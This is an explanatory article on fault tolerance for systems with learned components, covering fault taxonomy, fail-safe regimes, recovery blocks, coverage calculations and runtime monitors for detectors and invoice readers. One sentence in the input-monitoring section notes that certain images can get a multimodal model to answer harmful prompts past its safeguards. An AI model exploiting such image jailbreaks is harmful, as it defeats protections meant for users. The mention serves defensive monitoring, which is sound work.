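# Fault tolerance for AI components: monitoring, fallback and recovery

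## Faults, errors and failures in a system with a learned component

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep doing its job, or to stop without causing harm, after one of its parts has gone wrong. Engineers developed the idea for computers, aircraft and telephone networks, whose parts were circuits and hand-written programs. Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, the language model behind a customer-service page, and the agent that books a flight by calling other programs. Most of the existing vocabulary for what goes wrong also applies to learned components, but some of the assumptions behind it do not.

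### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which people mix up in everyday speech. A failure occurs when the service that reaches the user or the outside world departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The definition is qualified this way because somebody has to decide how far back to look for the cause.

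Suppose a team trains a car's camera-based detector on 200,000 street images (the numbers here are illustrative). The labelling instructions do not mention people who walk beside a bicycle, and the labellers mark all 3,000 of them "bicycle". Training on these labels produces wrong weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The wrong weights are the fault, which can lie dormant for months because people rarely push a bicycle across the road in front of the car. When a woman does, her image activates the fault. The network outputs "bicycle", and the car's internal map of the street shows a bicycle instead of a pedestrian. This wrong classification is the error. The planning software then predicts that the bicycle will continue along the lane, so the car does not brake for the woman, which is the failure.

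Many errors never cause a failure. If the system misclassifies a person, the next image may show her from a better angle and lead it to correct the class, or a radar may trigger the brakes anyway. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both cases and point out that some of the redundancy that stops errors is unplanned.

Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. If the system is the detector alone, the incorrect output "bicycle" is already a failure, because the detector's function is to give the planner correct labels. If the system is the whole car, the same output is a fault in one part, and the car has not failed yet. The chain from fault to failure therefore repeats at every level, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The chain also runs from one component to the next, sometimes with a delay. *A Computationally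 Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) gives the example of an automated vehicle in which a poor image leads, some time steps later, to a wrong detection, and later still to a wrong position estimate. To find the cause, an engineer has to look further back than the position estimate.

Standards differ in how they use these words. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for software engineering, in which "error" can mean a human mistake and "fault" the resulting defect in the software. By that usage, the labellers committed an error and the weights contain a fault. Two reviewers can agree about every event and still swap "error" and "fault", so it helps to check which usage a document follows before disputing it.

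### Detection and recovery

The team could have avoided the 3,000 wrong labels by writing better instructions, which would have been fault prevention. It could also test the detector on people with bicycles before release, find the problem, relabel and retrain, which is fault removal. Fault tolerance assumes that both have missed something and the car is on the road with bad weights.

Fault tolerance consists of detecting errors and recovering from them by bringing the system back to an acceptable state. A monitor detects errors by testing a component while it runs and raises an alarm when a test fails. Recovery can mean switching to a simpler behaviour or component, or to a person (fallback), returning to a saved earlier state (rollback), or taking a new action to offset one that cannot be undone, as a refund offsets a payment (compensation). Some designs use masking, which produces a correct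 result despite a faulty part without first identifying that part, for example by majority vote.

Detection and recovery are each of little use alone, and detection must leave enough time for recovery. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the car drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the woman is 40 metres ahead. With firm braking the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If a monitor detects within half a second that the radar echo does not fit the label "bicycle", the car covers 7 metres before it brakes and stops after 21, well short of her. If the monitor takes two seconds, the car covers 28 metres before it brakes and needs 42 in all, so it hits her even though the monitor detected the error. For this reason, the usual measure of a monitor, detection coverage, counts only the faults that the system detects in time to handle them.

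Successful recovery leaves the fault in place. The car that braked for the woman still has the same weights and will make the same error at the next crossing. To remove the fault, someone has to relabel the images and retrain the network. Avižienis and colleagues class this work as maintenance rather than fault tolerance because it involves an agent outside the system.

### How a part fails

A component can fail in three main ways, as seen by the software that called it. One such component is a language model that runs on a server, answers requests over a network, and returns the amount to pay on each invoice it reads.

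The learned component may stop and return no answer, in which case a timer in the calling program runs out. An answer that arrives after the deadline has much the same effect, and the same timer detects it.

A call to a learned component may return an error, for example because the server is overloaded or because the model's output does not parse as a number and the surrounding software rejects the request. The caller can then detect immediately that it has no result.

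The learned component may also return a wrong value that looks plausible. For example, it might read 1,840 euros on an invoice as 1,480 (illustrative figures) and return the answer on time, in the right format and without an error message. This is a silent fault, in which the result is well formed but its content is wrong. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts the loud failures of traditional software, which crashes or shows an error message, with a perception system that keeps running and classifies a truck as sky.

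Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for the opposite case, in which a part delivers nothing. They would call the wrong invoice amount an unsignaled content failure.

Silent faults can also take effect slowly. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich says he thinks they are more common in machine-learning systems than in other kinds, because a model adjusts to data that is going stale and its results decay gradually. In his example, a data table at Google Play, the company's app store, had not been updated for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

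How silent a fault is depends on what else the system checks. If the line items on the invoice add up to 1,840, a monitor that sums them will catch the answer 1,480, but a monitor that checks only the format will miss it. The summing monitor will also raise a false alarm when the model correctly reads an invoice with a discount printed outside the line items, because the total won't match the sum. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that a monitor flags as wrong.

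### Stopping safely and keeping going

After detection, a designer has to choose what state the system should end up in. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that engineers use common fault-tolerance terms loosely, and proposed definitions based on a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system stays safe and keeps providing its function at full performance. A fail-degraded system also stays safe and keeps providing its function, but at reduced performance.

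Their example is a car with electronic steering and two motors on the steering rack. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needs 20 newton-metres of torque from the motors. Motor A develops a fault and switches itself off so that it exerts no torque, which makes motor A fail-safe. If motor B can supply all 20, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only 12, and that is enough to steer safely, perhaps at lower speed, the steering is fail-degraded. If 12 is too little, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A shut down as designed.

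Whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. An invoice reader can stop safely if a clerk is available to take over its queue, but an aircraft in flight must keep some of its functions running. Automated cars have a planned stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, for trips they cannot complete. Stolte and colleagues note that the relevant documents define it differently. One equates it with a safe state, while another treats it as the condition the car can reach, which may still carry an unacceptable risk. For example, a car that stops in a fast lane at night is still in danger.

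These labels hold only for stated faults. A car may be fail-safe when its perception computer crashes, because a timer notices and the car pulls over, and fail-unsafe when the same computer outputs "bicycle". A data sheet that says "fail-safe" without saying for which faults has told a reviewer very little. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term differently again, for a system whose failures are all minor ones, to an acceptable extent.)

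### What learning changes

Stolte and colleagues assume a sufficient specification of the system and a full account of its technical limits, but a learned component usually has neither.

A correct sorting program returns the items it was given, in order, and another program can check that rule on every run. Nobody can write down a rule that takes the pixels of a street scene to the word "pedestrian", which is why developers train a network for the task. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this missing specification among the main obstacles to trusting such components, along with the fact that a network can give a wrong output a high confidence score. A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs, because it has no rule to check against and cannot simply trust the component's own score.

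The concept of failure still applies to a system with a learned component. Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to the system's intended function, which a specification only describes and may describe wrongly. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed whether or not any document defined "pedestrian". The fault is harder to identify. If the network misses one person at dusk, the cause might be bad labels, too few images of dusk, or nothing that anyone could find and repair.

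The second change is that a learned component produces some wrong outputs even when its code has no bug, its labels are clean and the input resembles the training data. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians in testing and a fleet of cars meets 2,000 pedestrians a day. The expected number of misses is 10 a day, and better training may reduce it to 5. Engineers therefore have to design the system to handle wrong outputs from the start, whereas with ordinary software they can at least hope to remove every bug.

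Khlaaf argues against treating a figure like the 0.5% as if it were the failure rate of a light bulb. Hardware reliability methods assume random breakdowns, but software fails systematically, from causes that only a design change removes. The detector repeatedly misses certain kinds of people in certain kinds of light. The 0.5% is still useful, but it depends on the mix of people and light in the test as much as on the detector, and it changes when that mix changes. Ten misses a day in summer can become forty in November even if the detector's weights stay the same.

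Copies of one model share its mistakes because they share its weights. Identical duplicates have long been a good protection against broken hardware, because two circuits rarely break in the same way at the same moment. Avižienis and colleagues warn that duplicates do not help against a design fault that the same input triggers every time, and that the channels then need separate designs. Wrong weights are a fault of this kind, so three copies of the detector that receive the same image of the woman with the bicycle will all output "bicycle", and a majority vote will not catch the error. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together for one reason. A language model that samples its words at random is a partial exception, since two copies may word an answer differently, but they still use the same weights and tend to repeat the same misconceptions.

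### Where faults enter

For most systems with a learned component, a reviewer can determine what the design can tolerate by checking seven places.

- Data: wrong labels, missing cases, duplicated records, a table that nobody updates any more.
- Training: a bug in the code that prepares the examples, an objective that rewards the wrong thing, a run that went unstable halfway and that nobody restarted.
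- Weights: a file damaged in copying, last month's version deployed by mistake, or too much accuracy lost in rounding the numbers to save memory.
- Hardware: a memory cell or processor that now and then gives a wrong result. *Robust AI* describes a fault at Facebook that occasionally returned a file size of zero for valid files, after which entries were missing from the output database.
- Serving software: the programs that feed the model and pass on its answers. They may swap the colour channels of an image, or cut off a long document without notice. A library update can break them with no change on the team's side.
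- Inputs: fog, a dirty lens, a deliberate attempt to mislead the model, or an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that meets people in winter clothes.
- Tools: the search engines, databases and other programs that an agent calls. A tool may return old data, or the agent may misread a correct reply. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, trace many agent faults to the joint between the two, where the model's free-form output has to fit the strict format that a program expects.

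The symptom of a failure seldom shows where the fault is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that a language model's wrong answer may come from an out-of-date document index or from an update the model's provider made without the user's knowledge. The first fault requires a fresh index and the second requires a return to the old version or a new round of tests, so retraining the model would waste money in either case.

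Lists like this one are also biased towards faults that somebody has found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a catalogue of silent failures in one working agent system, includes only incidents that have been fully investigated, so it omits all failures that have not yet been detected.

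## Which mechanisms depend on a monitoring signal

A few protective mechanisms work even against unnoticed faults because they treat every output the same way. Most others do nothing until a monitor raises an alarm. Silent faults produce no error message, so a reviewer of a system with a learned component should ask what would trigger each mechanism.

### What each mechanism has to know

Majority voting does not depend on a monitoring signal, because the system takes the answer that most of its models give, whether or not one of them is faulty.

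A fixed output limit doesn't need an alarm either. Suppose the software in an electric car caps the steering angle at 10 degrees. When the learned controller requests 40 degrees, the wheels turn 10, whatever caused the request. The cap limits the damage but doesn't correct the error, since the right angle may have been 3 degrees the other way. It also lets a wrong request for 8 degrees through unchanged. If the software rejects the 40-degree request instead of reducing it to 10, the limit is acting as a monitor, and something else must supply the angle.

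The remaining mechanisms start with an alarm, and some also need information about the failure. A retry sends the same request again, which helps if the server was briefly overloaded. If the weights are wrong, the second answer will usually be as wrong as the first, so retrying sensibly requires some information about how the component failed. Standby replacement replaces a failed unit with a spare, which requires identifying the failed unit. When two pricing models quote 40 and 55 euros for the same product, at least one has probably failed, but the disagreement alone does not show which one to replace.

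Rollback requires an estimate of when the damage began. If a corrupted table entered the system on Monday and the alarm came on Thursday, Wednesday's copy is corrupted too. Compensation requires knowing exactly which action to offset, such as which payment to refund. Randell and Lee (1978) treat error detection, damage assessment, error recovery and fault treatment as separate topics, and an alarm completes only error detection.

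Switching to a simpler controller, as in the Simplex architecture, depends on an alarm that comes while that controller can still keep the system safe. A person who takes over also needs an alarm early enough to act on, and some indication of what has gone wrong.

| Mechanism | Signal it needs | What happens if the signal never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | It works on every output and fails when most voters share a mistake |
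| Fixed output limit | None | It works on every output, but wrong values inside the limit pass |
| Retry | A timeout or error message, and a reason to think the fault is temporary | The caller uses the first answer |
| Standby replacement | An alarm that identifies the failed unit | The failed unit stays in service and the spare stays idle |
| Recovery block | A rejection by its acceptance test, or a timeout | The first version's result goes out |
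| Rollback | An alarm, and an estimate of when the damage began | The system builds on the damaged state, and new saved copies contain the damage |
| Compensation | An alarm that identifies the wrong action | The wrong payment or message stands |
| Switch to a simpler controller | An alarm while the simpler controller can still cope | The learned controller stays in charge |
| Handover to a person | An alarm early enough for the person to understand the situation | The person assumes that all is well |

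When a component crashes, its missing reply can serve as the signal, provided that a timer is running. A silent fault produces no missing reply, so a design that works well against crashes can be useless here because nothing triggers the switch to the spare, even when both are working.

### A recovery block, step by step

Brian Randell proposed the recovery block in 1975. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978, a reprint of the 1975 paper) aims the method at errors caused by leftover design mistakes as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. This makes it a natural candidate for learned components, because wrong weights are also design faults.

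A recovery block contains two or more different versions of the same function and an acceptance test, which checks whether a result is good enough to use. *Software Fault Tolerant* (Alsarraj, 2025) adds an executive, the program that runs the sequence, and often a watchdog timer for versions that take too long. The most efficient version, called the primary, comes first in the sequence, followed by the less efficient ones, called alternates.

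In the invoice reader example, the primary is a language model and the alternate is an older program that looks for the total at fixed positions on the page. The acceptance test adds up the line items and compares the sum with the total. An illustrative invoice has items of 1,200, 280 and 360 euros and a total of 1,840.

1. The executive saves the state. The company owes this supplier 12,000 euros, and the invoice has the status "unread".
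2. The primary runs. The model reads the total as 1,480 and raises the debt to 13,480.
3. The acceptance test adds the items, gets 1,840, and rejects the result.
4. The executive restores the state, so the debt is 12,000 again and the invoice is unread.
5. The alternate runs on the same invoice and reads 1,840. The test accepts this, and the debt becomes 13,840.
6. If the alternate had failed too, the executive would have restored the state once more and reported a failure to the program that called the block, which could pass the invoice to a clerk.

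The fourth step prevents the alternate from starting with the primary's damage. Without it, the company would owe the supplier 15,320 euros, the sum of the old debt and both readings. Randell's design included a "recovery cache", which automatically keeps the old values of variables that a version changes, so the programmer does not have to decide what to save. An invoice reader's state also includes database entries, which such a cache does not cover, so someone must still decide what to save there.

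Restoring the state also does not undo actions in the outside world. If the model had already sent the bank an order for 1,480 euros, setting the debt back to 12,000 would not recall the money. In *Software Design Techniques*, Johnson raises this problem for modules that control equipment and warns that the recovery block then becomes complicated. The simplest remedy is to hold back every payment until the acceptance test has passed. Where that is impossible, the system must compensate for payments it has already sent.

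### How good the acceptance test must be

As an illustration, suppose the model reads 10,000 invoices a month and gets 200 wrong. The acceptance test catches 90% of wrong amounts, and the alternate misreads 10% of the invoices it receives. The test stops 180 of the model's 200 mistakes and lets 20 through. The alternate then misreads 18 of the 180, of which the test catches about 16 and misses about 2. About 22 wrong amounts in total end up in the accounts.

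A perfect alternate would reduce the 22 remaining mistakes to 20, whereas a test that catches 99% of mistakes would reduce them to about 2, even with the same mediocre alternate. Improving the alternate achieves little because most of the remaining mistakes never reach it.

False alarms also add to the clerk's work. If the test rejects 1% of the 9,800 correct readings because a discount is listed outside the line items, 98 more invoices go to the alternate. The alternate reads most of them correctly, but its results fail the same test for the same reason. The clerk therefore receives about 114 invoices, 98 of which the model had read correctly.

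These figures assume that the test, the primary and the alternate make mistakes independently. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, lists this among the assumptions behind recovery blocks and considers it the main worry. In the invoice reader, the assumption can fail if the language model also supplies the line items. The model may skip the line for 360 euros and read the total as 1,480. The two remaining items add up to 1,480, so the test accepts the wrong amount. Extracting the line items with a separate program would make this less likely, though a bad scan could still cause errors in both.

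Melliar-Smith's probabilistic analysis led him to stress the need for very accurate acceptance tests. In *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat (1990) models the test as a part that can contain its own faults, alongside the primary and the alternate. Even a correct test enforces any mistakes in the specification. If the specification wrongly requires the total before tax, the test will reject every reading that includes the tax.

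Recovery blocks also require someone to write an acceptance test for each function. Avižienis contrasts them with N-version software, in which several different programs compute the same result and a general-purpose routine, which can serve many functions, checks whether they agree. A good acceptance test for invoices can check the arithmetic. No comparable rule exists for a street scene, where a test can at most check whether the output is plausible, for instance by rejecting one in which a pedestrian moves 20 metres between two images.

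Where a good acceptance test exists, the recovery block is a cautious way to introduce a learned component. Melliar-Smith saw it as a way to let flight-control software evolve without becoming less reliable, starting from a simple program and an acceptance test that had both passed very strict validation. A team can similarly install a new model as the primary and keep the proven program as the alternate, though how much of the old reliability the system retains depends on the test.

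### What detection coverage does to a pair of units

The benefit of a spare unit depends heavily on how well the monitor detects faults. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider made this dependence calculable in 1969 by introducing coverage, the probability that a system recovers once a fault has occurred. The following derivation uses c for detection coverage and assumes that recovery always succeeds after detection.

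Suppose two servers each read half of a company's invoices. Each fails in a given month with probability q, independently of the other. If the monitor detects that one has failed, the other takes over the whole queue. If it does not, wrong amounts from the failed server go into the accounts, and the pair as a whole has failed. There are three cases:

- Both servers work, with probability (1 − q)², and the pair works.
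- Both fail, with probability q², and the pair fails even if the monitor detects it, because neither server can take over.
- Exactly one fails, with probability 2q(1 − q), where the 2 is there because it can be either server. The pair then fails only if the monitor misses the fault, which has probability 1 − c.

The pair's probability of failure is therefore

q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 − c).

Suppose each server fails with probability q = 0.01. If the monitor detects every fault (c = 1), the pair fails with probability 0.0001, a hundredth of the probability for a single server. If the monitor misses one fault in ten (c = 0.9), the pair's failure probability is about 0.0021, roughly 20 times as high as with perfect detection. At c = 0.5 it is 0.01, the same as for one server, and at c = 0 it is 0.0199, almost twice that of one server.

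The break-even point of one half does not depend on q, because with c = 0.5 the formula becomes q² + q(1 − q), which equals q. The second server provides a spare but also adds another possible silent failure, and at that coverage the two effects cancel out.

When each server's failure probability q is small, undetected single failures are the main reason the pair fails, unless the monitor's coverage c is very high. At q = 0.01, an undetected single failure is as likely as a double failure when c is about 0.995, and more likely at any lower coverage. At c = 0.9, halving the share of failures the monitor misses helps about as much as halving the failure rate of both servers. The first lowers the probability that the pair fails to about 0.0011, and the second lowers it to about 0.0010.

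A single figure for c can mislead, because coverage differs from one kind of fault to another. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of failures are crashes and 20% are silent, and that a timer detects 99% of the crashes while the monitor detects 30% of the silent failures. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.85, and the pair fails with probability 0.003. Silent faults account for about 95% of the undetected failures, so a better timer would hardly change the result.

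The formula also depends on how the units share the work. If the second server is an idle spare, its silent failure does no harm until the first one fails. The system fails if the monitor misses the first server's fault, or if it detects the fault but the spare is broken too, so the probability of failure is q(1 − c) + q²c. This is about 0.0011 at c = 0.9 and 0.01 at c = 0, so the arrangement is never worse than a single server. In both arrangements, the q² term assumes independent failures. Two identical copies share any mistakes in their weights, so the chance that such mistakes make both fail together is close to q.

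### What practitioners use

In October 2020, researchers interviewed five practitioners from Finnish companies with 5 to 20 years of industrial experience in machine learning. Each interview took about two hours, starting with open questions and then covering a prepared list of mechanisms, most of them from traditional software engineering. The interviews predate today's language-model agents, and five people are too few to show how common a practice is, but the interviews are rare evidence of which ideas had reached working systems.

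All five interviewees brought up a mechanism that was not on the list, tracking the statistics of the inputs over time, and they often mentioned doing the same for outputs. If a system that used to approve half of all loan applications suddenly approves all of them, something has changed. This signal concerns many results at once, so it can justify going back to an earlier model, but it can't trigger a recovery block, which needs a judgment on a single result. It also misses some serious faults. One interviewee described a system in which each user received the predictions meant for the previous user. The outputs as a whole were the same as before, so their statistics would have looked normal.

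The interviewees found hard limits more useful on outputs than on inputs, for example to keep a system from putting two passengers in one seat. They warned against too many limits, which can restrict a model to the outputs its developers expected. One had used a default output for a media site, where the front page shows the most popular items if the recommendation model returns nothing acceptable.

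They considered recovery blocks made of different models somewhat useful if the system could recognise a wrong output. They were more inclined to decide in advance which model should handle which kind of input. That needs no alarm, but somebody has to know each model's strengths. Two of them preferred to divide requests among several models and gradually send more to those that did best. This method needs a measure of success, such as clicks on a recommendation, and a model that reads invoices gets no such feedback. Four of the five had seen voting in use, mostly inside what looked like a single model from the outside.

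*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works, of which 100 are academic and 36 come from "grey" sources such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. To find them, the researchers searched six databases, including a general web search, filtered the 9,147 results and followed citations. They excluded work on monitoring large language models, so the findings apply mainly to classifiers and other predictive models.

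Model performance, drift in the input data and anomalous inputs were among the most common monitoring targets in these works. The most direct way to measure performance is to compare predictions with the correct answers, but in operation those often arrive late or never. For example, a supplier may complain about a wrong payment weeks afterwards, which can still justify retraining but is too late to trigger a recovery block. Nearly half of the works used methods that need no correct answers, such as comparing old and new data, tracking the model's confidence and running a second model alongside the first. As Naveed and colleagues point out, a shift in the data does not always reduce performance, so some of the resulting alarms will be false.

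There is little evidence that these monitors work outside the laboratory. About 53% of the works reported tests in laboratory or academic settings, 24% gave at most a small example, and only 13% reported an evaluation in industry. Almost 70% of the grey literature mentioned no limitations, compared with 32% of the academic works.

Only one of the 136 works tracked how long recovery takes and how often a team has to roll a model back. This is partly because Naveed and colleagues excluded studies about adapting a system after a problem from their review. Even so, a monitoring tool usually supplies only the middle column of the table above. A team that buys one still has to connect its alarms to a mechanism that acts on them and measure the coverage of the two together.

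## Choosing what to monitor

In almost any system with a learned component, a sensor or user supplies an input, the component computes internal values from it and passes an output to the rest of the system, and later events sometimes show whether that output was right. A team can monitor any of these stages, and its choice largely determines which faults the monitor can detect.

Ferreira and colleagues, in a survey of monitors for perception whose journal version appeared in 2025, classify monitors by whether they are part of the model or separate from it. To build a monitor into the model, developers train the network to estimate its own uncertainty, or to reject some inputs, alongside its main task, so changing the monitor can mean retraining the model. A separate monitor is a program that reads the model's inputs, internal values or outputs, or data from another sensor. A team that has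 bought or downloaded its model will usually prefer a separate monitor.

The survey also sorts problem inputs into categories. These include bad weather, sensor defects, deliberate attacks, objects outside the model's classes, such as a dog when the network has no label for dogs, and familiar objects in a strange form, such as an overturned truck. The last category is ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong, which many monitors detect poorly.

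### Health signals

The simplest monitors check whether a component is running but not whether its output is correct. A heartbeat is a short message that the component sends at fixed intervals, and a timer raises an alarm when the messages stop. For example, if a detector processed ten images a second and sent a heartbeat after each, three missed messages would reveal a crash within about 0.3 seconds. The loop that processes the images has to send the heartbeat, because a separate thread could keep sending it for hours after the detector has hung.

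Latency is the time between a request and its answer. Teams often track the time within which 99% of answers arrive, because an average hides a few very slow ones. Rising latency may point to an overloaded server or an overheating processor before either stops working. A language model takes longer to generate longer answers, so time per generated word is a better signal than total time.

Invalid numbers need their own check. Dividing zero by zero, for example, produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through later calculations. Testing whether NaN is greater or smaller than any number always returns false. If the software reports a pedestrian only when the detector's score is above 0.5, a NaN score makes it report an empty road and no error. A range check catches NaN if it accepts only scores between 0 and 1, but not if it only rejects scores below 0 or above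 1.

Together these signals catch crashes, hangs, overload and some damaged weight files, but not silent faults.

### Inputs

A range check compares an input, or the conditions under which it was collected, with fixed limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The check compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which other sensors would supply, with the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way.

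Engineers can verify simple rules like these, but matching them to the data is difficult. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the operating conditions, and they dropped the rest before training. The rules also miss whatever the extra sensors do not measure, which here included the weather and the light.

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from the training data. Dario and colleagues calculated four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a probability distribution to each property, and their monitor flags a new image if any of the four falls in an extreme tail, for example the outermost 1%. This kind of monitor can detect glare, darkness and sensor noise, but it is unlikely to detect an overturned truck, because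 the image has ordinary brightness and edges.

Reconstruction error can pick up more of the content. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. After training on ordinary images, it should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. With xᵢ for the value of pixel i, x̂ᵢ for its rebuilt value and n for the number of pixels, a common form of the error is

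e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

and the monitor raises an alarm when e(x) exceeds a threshold.

SelfOracle (Stocco et al., 2020) was an early system of this kind. It monitored the camera images of a simulated self-driving car and used unexpected conditions, such as a change in the weather, to predict that the car was about to misbehave. A simulator lets researchers run the same trip with and without the monitor and count the dangerous events it prevents, rather than the odd images it flags.

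However, the autoencoder is itself learned, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that it may generalise differently from the model it protects. It may accurately reconstruct an image that the detector cannot handle, or fail to reconstruct one that the detector handles correctly.

A system with several inputs may need several monitors. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing every data path (each input source, intermediate result and output) and deciding which threats are realistic on each, since monitoring everything takes too many resources. It mentions language models that also accept images. Certain images can get such a model to answer a harmful prompt that its safeguards would otherwise stop, so detecting this attack requires monitoring the images as well as the text.

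### Internal values

Activations are the values that a network's layers compute from an input. They carry information that the input alone does not, because two networks trained on the same data can still respond differently to the same new image.

One way to use them is to measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. Let h be the list of activations for a new input, μ the average list for one class in training, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

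D(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

With several classes, the monitor calculates D for each and uses the smallest value.

Suppose a network has only two activations. For pedestrians, both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. One new image gives (2, 2) and another gives (2, −2). Both points are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second image is much more unusual because its activations moved in opposite directions, which they rarely did in training.

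Other monitors store patterns from the training data. One version records which neurons were active for each training input and flags combinations it has not recorded. Another stores the smallest and largest value of each activation, which define a box, and flags any input whose activations fall outside it. The box monitor is fast and needs no distance formula, but a single extreme training image can make the box much too large. Dario and colleagues used boxes for runway detection and built them only from correct detections.

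Tracking activations over several frames may also help. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that finds road users in data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They reduced the activations in each frame to simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, and trained a small network to recognise from these whether the detector had missed an object in the corridor ahead of the car. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor ranked the pair correctly 68.6% of the time using statistics from a single frame and 70.4% using four successive frames, compared with 50% for guessing.

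Adding history improves the monitor only slightly, and its overall performance is still limited. To catch half of the frames with a miss, it has to flag 24% of the good frames, and to catch 95%, it has to flag 76%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a low-overhead extra signal and do not claim that it can assure safety by itself.

It is hard to know in advance which layer to monitor. The early and middle layers gave the best results in the lidar study, but Ferreira and colleagues found no general guidance that holds across datasets. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more targeted test that identifies the features the network's final stage relies on and discards the prediction when they are absent. The network can give a confident answer without those features, even when the image looks valid.

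Many teams have no access to activations. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that companies often assemble autonomous systems from components that other firms have trained, and see neither the weights nor the training data. A company that calls a language model over a network and receives only text usually cannot see them either.

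### Outputs

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest pₖ, and the monitor raises an alarm when it is low. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A high energy score is the warning sign. Suppose a network gives the classes "pedestrian", "bicycle" and "sign" the logits 16, 12 and 11 for one image and 6, 2 and 1 for another (illustrative numbers). The maximum softmax probability is 0.976 for both images because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy is −16.0 for the first image and −6.0 for the second. If unfamiliar images tend to produce small logits, the second image's higher energy will reveal it as suspicious, even though its softmax probability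 is the same.

Both scores need almost no computation, but neither catches a confident mistake with large logits. Ferreira and colleagues report that such scores have shown promise at spotting unusual inputs but are worse at spotting the model's errors. They are weaker still when a detector misses an object, because an undetected object has no score. Yatbaz and colleagues tried using the highest score in each lidar frame as a warning signal, and it ranked pairs of frames correctly only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They think this is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, at least one of which gets a high score.

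Plausibility checks test results against knowledge about the world, for instance that no pedestrian is four metres tall. They catch absurd results from any cause but, like a fixed output limit, miss wrong values that look normal.

A monitor can check whether a detector's results are consistent over time. If an object appears, disappears and reappears in successive images, it is probably real, and the detector probably missed it in between. This monitor needs no access to the model and no extra sensor, but it cannot catch an object that the detector misses in every image.

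A separate sensor can fill that gap. One method that Ferreira and colleagues describe compares a camera network's map of the scene with distances from a lidar. This works for questions about where things are, but a lidar cannot confirm that a sign reads "50". (Comparing the answers of several models is a related idea with its own difficulties.)

Some wrong outputs do no harm. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. They therefore monitor whether the whole system is likely to violate a safety requirement. In one of their simulations, an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. They forecast its distance from the centreline minus 5 metres, which becomes positive when the aircraft breaks the rule.

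The monitor uses the learned component's recent outputs, recent values of this distance and conditions such as cloud cover to predict a range of future distances. It raises an alarm if the worst value in that range is unsafe. For example, if the aircraft is 3 metres off and the forecast runs from 3.2 to 5.4 metres, the monitor raises an alarm because 5.4 metres would be unsafe, even though the most likely value is still safe (illustrative numbers). The method doesn't require access to the network's internals. It does require a trustworthy measurement of the true distance during operation, for example from satellite positioning, and an invoice reader has no equivalent measurement.

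### Outcomes that arrive later

User reports are biased evidence of whether past outputs were right. If a model misreads an invoice and the supplier receives 1,480 euros instead of 1,840, the supplier will complain, but a supplier who receives too much may keep quiet. A team that counts complaints will therefore underestimate how often its model reads amounts too high.

Corrections are more systematic. If a clerk confirms or edits each amount before payment, every edit is a labelled mistake that requires no extra labelling work. But a clerk who has seen 500 correct amounts in a row may start to confirm without looking, and the correction rate will then fall even though the model hasn't improved.

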